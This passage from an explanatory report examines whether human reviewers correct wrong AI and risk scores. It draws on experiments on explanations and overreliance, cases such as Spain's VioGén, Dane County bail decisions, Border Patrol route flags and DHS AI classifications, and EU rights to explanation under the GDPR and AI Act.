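In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the LLM was right (a) and lowered it by 8.7 points when the LLM was wrong (b). With an LLM that is right half the time, overall accuracy therefore falls by 1.1 points. If people reacted in the same way to an LLM that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by 5 points, although they would be no better at noticing its mistakes. The maze experiments are consistent with this account, because an explanation that makes an answer easy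 to check can make b negative, which means that accuracy improves even when the AI is wrong.

The two meta-analyses also used different comparisons. The 2026 finding about explanations concerns people with AI against people alone, and people can gain on that measure just by following a better AI more often. The table gives average differences in standard deviations:

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
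|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 result for explanations is also exploratory. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without, and AI agents extracted the data, of which the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

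The user's skill also matters. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, a convincing explanation is less likely to mislead an experienced analyst than a newcomer, though dashboards often give newcomers the most guidance.

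Explanations of threat scores can make analysts' decisions more accurate overall and still do more harm than good. Suppose an agent clears 1,000 alerts, 50 of which are real threats, and explanations lead analysts to accept 10 percentage points more of the correct clearances and 5 percentage points more of the wrong ones. That saves 95 needless checks but adds 2.5 missed threats. If a missed threat is 50 times as harmful as a needless check, the extra misses do as much harm as 125 needless checks, which outweighs the 95 saved.

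### Deciding first

Making analysts record a verdict before they see the AI's also shows whether seeing it led them to change a right answer to a wrong one, a benefit separate from the one Buçinca and colleagues measured. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that agreement with a wrong AI doesn't prove overreliance, because the person may have made the same mistake alone.

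The main drawback is that the AI saves analysts little time if they have to investigate every alert before seeing its verdict. A SOC could limit the requirement to alerts where a miss would do serious damage.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but on average they did not rate them significantly lower for trust or preference. However, people who trusted or liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A SOC that chooses the dashboard its analysts like best could therefore pick the one that misleads them most. People who enjoy demanding thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing.

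Evidence from professionals is scarce. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and list cognitive forcing among the measures that helped, but 20 of the studies used non-specialists. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms and always decided before seeing the AI's diagnosis. When they trusted the AI highly, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Because every doctor decided first, the experiment can't show how much this helped, but it clearly didn't stop them from accepting wrong diagnoses.

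### Showing evidence for and against

A dashboard could show both the reasons to accept its verdict and the best reasons to doubt it, such as a travel booking in the case of the login alert.

Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this that highlighted the words that most strongly supported the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to follow the AI in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

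Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the arguments. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a separate model. The arguments were GPT-4's guesses about how each fact about a person might have led to the recommendation. The researchers wrote in the prompt that the study aimed to enhance trust in AI advice. Among the 284 participants, showing the arguments one by one or all together did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

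The researchers then let an algorithm choose which analyses to show. It estimated what the person would have decided alone, combined this with the model's recommendation to get a target decision, and picked the analyses most likely to steer the person towards it. On the income task, 66% of the first analyses it showed supported the model's recommendation when the target matched that recommendation, but only 5% did when the target differed.

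In a second experiment with 844 participants, this selection significantly reduced overreliance on both tasks compared with showing the recommendation alone. It raised accuracy on the income task, but Li and colleagues report no significant gain over the recommendation alone on the reoffending task. People also read fewer analyses, about three per case instead of five on the income task.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback of the method, which is that whoever sets the target can steer the decision. Someone could use it to push for harsher treatment of a particular group. The method also needs data on how people respond to each argument. Always showing the strongest argument on each side would be less open to manipulation, but the income experiment doesn't show that this would work as well. All the participants were online workers, not professionals.

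### Adapting explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested arguments on either side with doctors and laypeople, and adjusted what the AI showed each person to how much they trusted it. Everyone worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions (30 people per condition), and doctors made diagnoses (20 per condition).

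When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. Doctors had been rejecting 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was not. Across the tasks, the explanations reduced underreliance when trust was low by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. Showing explanations on every case worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

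When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20% when trust was high. They also worked less well when people saw them every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

This is the best evidence from professionals for any of these remedies, though the groups were small and the doctors came from an online recruitment site. When people saw a supporting explanation, they also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the pause may have contributed to the effect.

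In practice, it is hard to know how much an analyst trusts the system. Asking after every alert would be tiresome, and Srinivasan and Thomason's attempts to infer trust from behaviour were poor at detecting both high and low trust (F1 of 0.5 at best). High trust can also be justified if the AI is much better than the analyst. A dashboard that hides its reasons most of the time may frustrate a supervisor reviewing the decision, so the reasons should at least remain on record.

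### Forced delay

A pause is the simplest remedy to add. Srinivasan and Thomason made laypeople with high trust in the AI wait 10 seconds after seeing its answer before they could decide, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. But when trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help. The timing may matter, since people had an answer to reconsider only during the first pause.

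At 96 alerts per shift, a 10-second pause on every alert adds up to 16 minutes, and a 30-second pause adds up to 48. Pausing only when trust is high or on high-stakes alerts would take less time. The researchers did not test the pause on the doctors, and a busy analyst could spend it looking at another screen.

### Planted test cases with feedback

Analysts may never learn that they closed a real threat, so they have little chance to discover when explanations mislead them. A SOC could occasionally show them a resolved alert with a deliberately wrong verdict and a convincing explanation, then tell them the correct answer immediately afterwards.

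The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone feedback after each answer, which people may have learned from on the book reviews, where the AI's mistakes were obvious. On the other two tasks, explanations still lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors also received feedback on every case, but the study had no comparison group without feedback. Neither experiment tested whether occasional planted errors teach people to recognise later ones.

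Too many planted errors could make analysts distrust a good system, and the doctors' rejection of correct diagnoses shows the harm this can do. The planted cases should resemble the system's real mistakes, and analysts should know how common those mistakes are in live work. If one alert in 50 is a test, an analyst will see about two tests per shift and spend about ten minutes on them, at five minutes each. Over 20 shifts, each analyst will see about 40 tests, enough to estimate roughly how often that person accepts a wrong verdict.

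## Do police officers, border officers and judges correct wrong risk scores?

Police forces, courts and border agencies often defend risk scores (their usual name for threat scores about people) by saying that a person makes the final decision. This is a safeguard only if that person can tell when a score is wrong. In the best experiment so far, judges made better decisions than they would have by following the score alone, but seeing the score did not improve their decisions. Published figures on police and border officers mostly show how often they accept a score, not whether the scores they reject are wrong.

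To correct a score, a reviewer needs time to check it and information that the software doesn't have. Border officers have little time. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2023) told Congress that more than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day enter the country at San Ysidro, California, and that officers have less than a minute to assess each one. DHS uses this to argue for machine flags, and the argument is reasonable, because one extra minute for every vehicle would take about 670 hours of work a day, while ten extra minutes for the 1% with the highest scores would take about 67. Officers could then correct false alarms among the 400 flagged vehicles, but they would have no extra time to notice a smuggler the software had missed.

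Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the score, both under the rules and in practice. An officer who lowers a risk level may get the blame if somebody is then hurt, whereas one who accepts a level that was too low can point to the software. Reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out, too. Without that feedback, an officer can overrule scores badly for years and still believe that experience has improved their judgment.

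### Spain's VioGén system

Spain launched VioGén in 2007 to help protect victims of domestic violence. A police officer asks the victim questions and enters her answers into the software, which produces a risk level from negligible to extreme. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the main national police forces and hundreds of local ones use it. Officers reassess the risk periodically, more often when the level is high, so if a score is too low, their next chance to correct it also comes later. Judges can use the result when they consider a restraining order.

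Officers can change the software's risk level and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. Officials said that officers accept the software's level about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, lists the same figure among its most concerning findings.

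A high acceptance rate doesn't prove blind trust, however. Suppose the software gets the risk level wrong for 50 of 1,000 women in each of two towns, and officers in both towns accept 95% of the levels it assigns. In the first town, officers correct exactly the 50 wrong levels. In the second, they change 50 at random, which corrects two or three wrong levels but makes 47 or 48 right ones wrong, so about 95 women end up with the wrong level.

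Another innocent explanation for the 95% is that the officer enters the answers, so the score may already reflect much of what the officer noticed. But this also makes the review a weaker safeguard, because if a frightened woman plays down the threats against her, the officer and the software will both underestimate the danger.

Spain's Interior Ministry reports that about 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. These scores weren't necessarily wrong, because some women with well-calibrated low scores will still suffer further harm. The label "negligible" is a bigger problem, since few people would describe an 8% chance of further harm that way. The true rates may be higher, because the figures include only reported harm.

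At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The scores could still be informative if most assessed women receive those ratings. If 85% did, for example, women with higher ratings were killed at more than four times the rate of the others. Women with higher ratings should also get more protection, which would hide part of the difference in danger. Judging human review requires knowing whether officers had information at the time that pointed to a higher rating for any of the 55.

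Police records could help show whether officers correct wrong scores, but outsiders have had little access to them. Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, offered the government a free and confidential internal audit of VioGén (Eticas, 2024). Officials welcomed the idea but never took it up, so in 2021 Eticas began reconstructing the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score. A woman who doesn't know her score can't tell the officer that it seems too low. The women interviewed may not be typical, since they were in touch with a support organisation.

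The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). All the figures above describe the earlier version. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the Spanish judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, called VioGén the best device available for protecting women's lives. She may be right, since officers might otherwise have to judge the danger without it. Testing that would require comparing decisions made with and without the score.

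### Bail decisions in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of the cases, so that decisions made with and without it could be compared.

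The PSA uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The judge sees a score from one to six for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the judge set cash bail:

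| PSA recommendation | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 70% of cases without seeing the PSA and 76% after seeing it. The share of people who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, so the PSA mainly influenced which people had to pay it. Even after seeing the PSA, the judge rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, roughly five times the rate at which Spanish police change a VioGén level. In most of these cases, the judge was more lenient than the PSA recommended.

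To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime or misses court, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. They could not observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, judges with the PSA set cash bail just as often but release 10 fewer future offenders. Those 10 must now be among the people with cash bail, and 10 harmless people must have gone free in their place, which makes 20 fewer mistakes. In general, with everything measured as a share of cases,

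change in mistakes = 2 × change in harmful releases + change in cash bail

The PSA did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge's overrides of its recommendation were not reliably correct either.

The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. No court followed the recommendations automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the number of mistakes, but the range shows that following the PSA alone would have meant cash bail for more people who didn't need it and more mistakes overall in predicting violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved greatly since 2024.

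Human review did some good in Dane County because the judge rejected many of the PSA's harsher recommendations, but the judge was about as accurate without the PSA. These conclusions depend on weighting both kinds of mistake equally, and a court that considered a violent crime far worse than needless cash bail might prefer a stricter system. The researchers describe the data as interim and the analysis as an illustration of their method. The same judge also decided cases with and without the PSA, so what the judge learned in one group of cases may have influenced decisions in the other and made the PSA's effect look smaller.

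In *Man and Machine*, a review of studies on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to the advice.

### Drivers flagged for their route

The judge in Dane County knew where the recommendation came from, but US police officers often know much less about the cars that the Border Patrol asks them to stop. Tau and Burke (2025) describe this programme in an Associated Press report, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*.

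Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, record the licence plates and locations of passing vehicles. An algorithm looks for unusual routes, and an agent inspects the vehicles it flags. Drivers have drawn suspicion for taking back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. The agent may then ask local police to stop the car, and an officer finds a traffic offence to justify the stop. Police call these "whisper stops" because the stated offence conceals the tip.

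In theory, the agent and the local officer both review each flag. The agent can see where the vehicle has been, but how the algorithm defines an odd route is unknown. The officer may see only a message in a group chat. In logs from one such chat, agents and Texas deputies trade tips based on little more than a vehicle's quick trip to the border region and back.

In 2022, Border Patrol agents noticed that Alek Schott had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the border, stayed overnight and met a woman at his hotel. She was a colleague, and they were on their way to a business meeting. At the agents' request, Texas deputies stopped Schott, held him for over an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Joel Babb, the deputy who made the stop, later testified that federal agents "have a lot of toys". Someone who knows that little about where a tip came from can't judge how reliable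 it is.

Sometimes an officer corrects a mistake only after stopping a driver, who supplies the missing information. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip for "suspicious travel patterns". By her account, the officer said he was with the FBI and doubted that she had been in New Orleans, because the plate data showed no sightings there. He relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He had treated a gap in the data as evidence that she was lying.

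Officers don't always drop their suspicion when a search finds nothing. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small delivery company, after a Border Patrol tip that his truck might contain contraband. They found none, but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

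Accounts differ on how often the flags are right. One former agent claimed an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successes based solely on plate patterns. After searching Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If only one flagged car in ten contains contraband, the threshold rule justifies a stop only when missing a smuggler is more than nine times as harmful as stopping an innocent driver. That might be true of a two-minute conversation but not of an hour's search.

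All three figures are personal recollections. The Border Patrol could check them by counting its tips, the resulting stops and the contraband found. Secrecy makes this harder, because a police report that omits the tip doesn't link the search result to the flag. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), told the Associated Press that strict policies, federal law and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It declined to give operational details, citing national security.

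In September 2026 a federal jury in San Antonio found Bexar County, whose deputies had stopped Schott, liable for running an unconstitutional traffic stop scheme, according to a press release from his law firm, the Institute for Justice (*Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program*, 2026). The verdict was against the county, not the Border Patrol, and it doesn't establish how accurate the flags are.

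### Does human review make a tool low-impact?

The dispute over the value of human review now also concerns federal rules. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training, human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. A tool is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain law enforcement uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals and the tracking of private vehicles over time, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

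DHS, which includes CBP and the immigration enforcement agency ICE, has often rebutted the presumption that an AI use is high-impact. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS argued that the tool only supports a decision and isn't a principal basis for it.

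ELITE helps ICE officers find people to deport. DHS says the tool outputs only addresses drawn from records such as warrants. Officers review and validate these leads before they act, according to DHS's account in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, rejects this defence because people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it. Her main example is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" them to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

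The memorandum partly supports each side. A footnote says that AI can be part of a decision process without its output being a principal basis for the decision, as DHS argues. But the main text says that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so human review alone doesn't exempt it. The phrase "a principal basis" also allows for more than one such basis.

The judge in Dane County rejected a quarter of the recommendations, so Froude's argument is too strong if it means that reviewers can't disagree. But the PSA did influence the judge, and being free to reject it didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. It is more useful to ask what an officer would have done without the output, and what the officer can check before somebody gets hurt or loses their freedom. Agents might never have gone to the spot without the tower's alert, but once there they can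 see whether anyone is present.

An ELITE lead can be harder to check. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how officers see possible targets on a map with an "address confidence" score. An ICE officer testified that a raid in Oregon was based on an ELITE lead and compared the software to Google Maps, but he didn't know what data the recommendations came from. Officers could still watch a house or look for other records of who lives there, but they can't evaluate a confidence score without knowing what it is based on.

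Officers may sometimes be allowed to ignore the evidence they would need to correct a wrong result. Laperruque quotes the congressman Bennie Thompson, who says ICE officials told him that a match in Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, is "definitive". By his account, an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies its holder as a foreigner. DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but in January ICE had not yet set up a way to appeal its results.

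DHS filled in many of the missing safeguards in a July update, three months after the deadline. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found that CBP had removed a traveller identity tool from the high-impact category without giving a reason. ICE reclassified its licence plate analysis tool as a pilot, which can exempt it from most of the requirements, and deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending.

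A revised DHS directive, in force since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes critics who object that waivers never expire and that no independent office has to review them. ICE told her that its use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting rules. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy. M-25-21 allows agencies to waive its safeguards, but only with a written risk assessment, yearly recertification, a report to OMB and, where the law permits, a public summary. Those conditions should still apply when DHS waives M-25-21's safeguards, but they don't cover bans that DHS imposed on itself.

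The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information, but it didn't assess whether the tools were accurate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. DHS could strengthen its case by publishing how many ELITE leads officers reject and how often the addresses they accept are wrong. An independent check of a random sample of rejected leads would show whether officers are rejecting the right ones.

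## What must a flagged person be told, and what may be kept secret?

If a reviewer misses a wrong score, the flagged person may be the only one left with a reason to look for the mistake. They also know things the reviewer doesn't, such as why they were travelling, but they can't use that knowledge unless they learn what counted against them. EU law gives many flagged people a right to an explanation they can understand, with wide exceptions for the police and security services. US federal law gives no such general right.

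Unlike an analyst, a flagged person may not know that a score exists, and may be unable to look at the data behind it or close the case. They first need to be told that software scored them and that the score affected the decision. The Texas drivers whom deputies stopped for minor traffic offences couldn't challenge the Border Patrol's tip at the roadside, because nobody told them about it. Flagged people also need to see the data, so that they can correct a wrong address or a debt that belongs to somebody else.

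A flagged person must be told the deciding reason in enough detail to answer it. A driver can't answer "suspicious travel pattern", but a driver who is told "you drove to the border region and came back the next day" can explain that there was a business meeting. Someone with the power to change the decision must then consider the reply promptly, because an appeal that succeeds a year after the flight is of little use to the traveller.

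### A match to the wrong person

In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from the credit agency TransUnion included an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy did not mention the alert. TransUnion told him about it in a separate letter, which left out the summary of his rights. His lawsuit reached the US Supreme Court as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

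An attribution chart for this alert would have had one long bar, labelled "name". It would have been faithful but no help to him. A counterfactual such as "with a different name, there would have been no alert" would not have helped either, because he could not act on it. He needed to see the entry he had supposedly matched, including its date of birth.

Suppose 200 people in a country share a name, one of them is on the list, and their births are spread evenly over 50 years. The chance that a matching person is the listed one depends on what the software compares:

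| Details that match | Other people who also match | Chance of being the listed person |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 199 | 0.5% |
| Name and year of birth | About 4 | About 20% |
| Name and full date of birth | About 0.01 | About 99% |

The date of birth could have cleared Ramirez at once, but the software didn't use it. An attribution covers only the inputs that the software used, so it can't show that the most useful one was left out.

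### When does a score count as a decision?

The main EU rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Someone who faces such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

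In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the defence that companies selling scores only calculate a number and their customers make the decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how her score had been calculated, SCHUFA described the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy.

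The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender that made the decision usually couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor of fraud scores. If a bank freezes every account that scores above 90, the vendor's score largely decides who loses access to their account, which is a serious effect. An online shop that automatically declines a payment may also draw strongly on a score, but losing one purchase probably isn't serious enough for Article 22.

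The Court did not say how strong "strongly" is. If the bank's staff investigate each account and release a third of them, the bank can argue that people make the decisions. Its customers might then have no right to an explanation of the score under these provisions, even if the staff investigate badly.

### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

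An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to work out what information CK should get. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers.

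The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK has a right to a concise and understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to tell which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. A company cannot avoid the duty to explain on the grounds that its calculation is complicated.

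The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years". Someone with no mathematical training can understand it and check whether the address record is right. But a company can usually choose among many counterfactuals, and one that mentions the address may leave out a more questionable factor, such as the customer's age.

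The ruling treats access to the data as a separate right from an explanation of the method. CK may see her data to check that it is correct, whatever explanation she gets. Someone in Ramirez's position would need access to the data more than the explanation, because the software applied its method correctly to the wrong person.

Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable result it sent to CK. This matters because a clear explanation can still be false, and an outsider often can't tell. The expert's list of other people's scores would have allowed a check, but it could expose those people's data.

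If a company believes that an explanation would reveal such data or a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company can therefore still keep its formula from a customer, but it can't decide alone whether secrecy is necessary. The procedure is slow. In CK's case, which began with a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's answer.

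### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under the current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can demand an explanation from an organisation that based a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

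Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems in fields such as policing, migration, justice and employment. They include software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A woman in Spain who gets too little protection because of a low VioGén level might therefore be able to use Article 86, if VioGén's software counts as AI.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has three main exceptions. It doesn't cover AI used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. EU or national law can restrict it further. And it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, infers in an opinion piece that Article 86 matters only when a person can't get an explanation under the GDPR. On that reading, it is still important in border and police work, where an officer normally makes the final decision.

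Article 86 of the EU AI Act does less for people whom a bank flags. Annex III covers software that assesses creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a customer with a frozen account will usually have to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI's role in the decision rather than of how the AI works. An answer such as "Our software flagged your application, and an officer refused it because your documents contradicted each other" might be enough, although it doesn't explain why the software flagged the application.

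It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus did not change or postpone Article 86. But according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, they postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

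An organisation could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A flagged person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The second argument fits the amendments better, because they name the postponed sections precisely. The advantage of the first is that nobody has to guess which systems are high-risk before the rules apply.

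Older systems have more time to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and 31 December 2030 for AI in the EU's large shared databases. If a public authority flags someone in 2027, that person could have a legal right that the authority says it doesn't yet have to respect.

### Separate rules for police and national security

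The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, bans fully automated decisions that seriously harm a person unless a law permits them and guarantees at least the chance to have a human intervene. It also lets people ask for their data, but the list of what they can request doesn't include the logic behind an automated decision. National law can also restrict access to protect an investigation or public security.

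When the police refuse access, the person can ask the data protection authority to check the data on their behalf. The authority may reveal very little. In a Belgian case that the Court of Justice decided in November 2023, a man was refused a security clearance because police records showed he had taken part in demonstrations. The supervisory body for police data told him only that it had made the necessary checks. The Court held that he must be able to challenge this answer before a judge who can examine the grounds and evidence behind it.

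National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, and neither the GDPR nor the directive applies to intelligence services' own work in this field. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, so a flagged person may be entitled to some information, but their rights vary by country.

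### The passenger-data ruling

Another ruling by the Court of Justice sets limits on the software itself. Airlines must send EU governments passenger data, such as names, routes and payment details, for flights into and out of the EU. National police units check the data against databases of wanted people and against preset criteria meant to identify unknown suspects. An officer must review each match before passing it on. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged this law, and the Court ruled on it in June 2022.

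The Court let the system continue but interpreted its rules narrowly. Because the criteria have to be set in advance, the police can't use a self-learning system that changes its own criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human review. The Court also worried that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger can't argue that the program was wrong, and may lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

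The ruling also allows authorities to withhold the exact criteria when they first act on a match, but they must make sure the passenger understands how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where this would threaten state security.

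In 2018 and 2019, human review rejected at least five of every six automated matches. A passenger who gets no explanation has to rely entirely on the reviewing officer to catch a false match.

*Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the ruling as excluding AI from identifying risk criteria. This is broader than the Court's wording. A program that learned from old data but then stayed fixed, with people reviewing every criterion, would not change itself. It might still fail the second test, because a fixed model with hundreds of inputs can be as opaque as one that keeps learning.

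### Refusals under ETIAS

These rules will soon affect many more travellers. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen citizens of 59 visa-free countries before short visits to 30 European countries, according to *ETIAS/EES*, a page by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Airlines will have to turn away anyone without a valid authorisation.

ETIAS has not started. It was due in late 2026, but *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed it indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) said in October that a start before 2027 was unlikely. The EU first wants its new border database, the Entry/Exit System, to run reliably, after its launch in April caused software problems and long queues.

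ETIAS will compare each application with police and migration databases and a watchlist. It will also apply screening rules based on risk indicators, which are combinations of facts that officials associate with security, illegal immigration or health risks. Frontex expects the software to approve about 97% of applications within minutes and staff to review the remaining 3%. If one applicant in 10,000 is a threat, and the software flags every threat, only about one in 300 flagged applicants is a threat.

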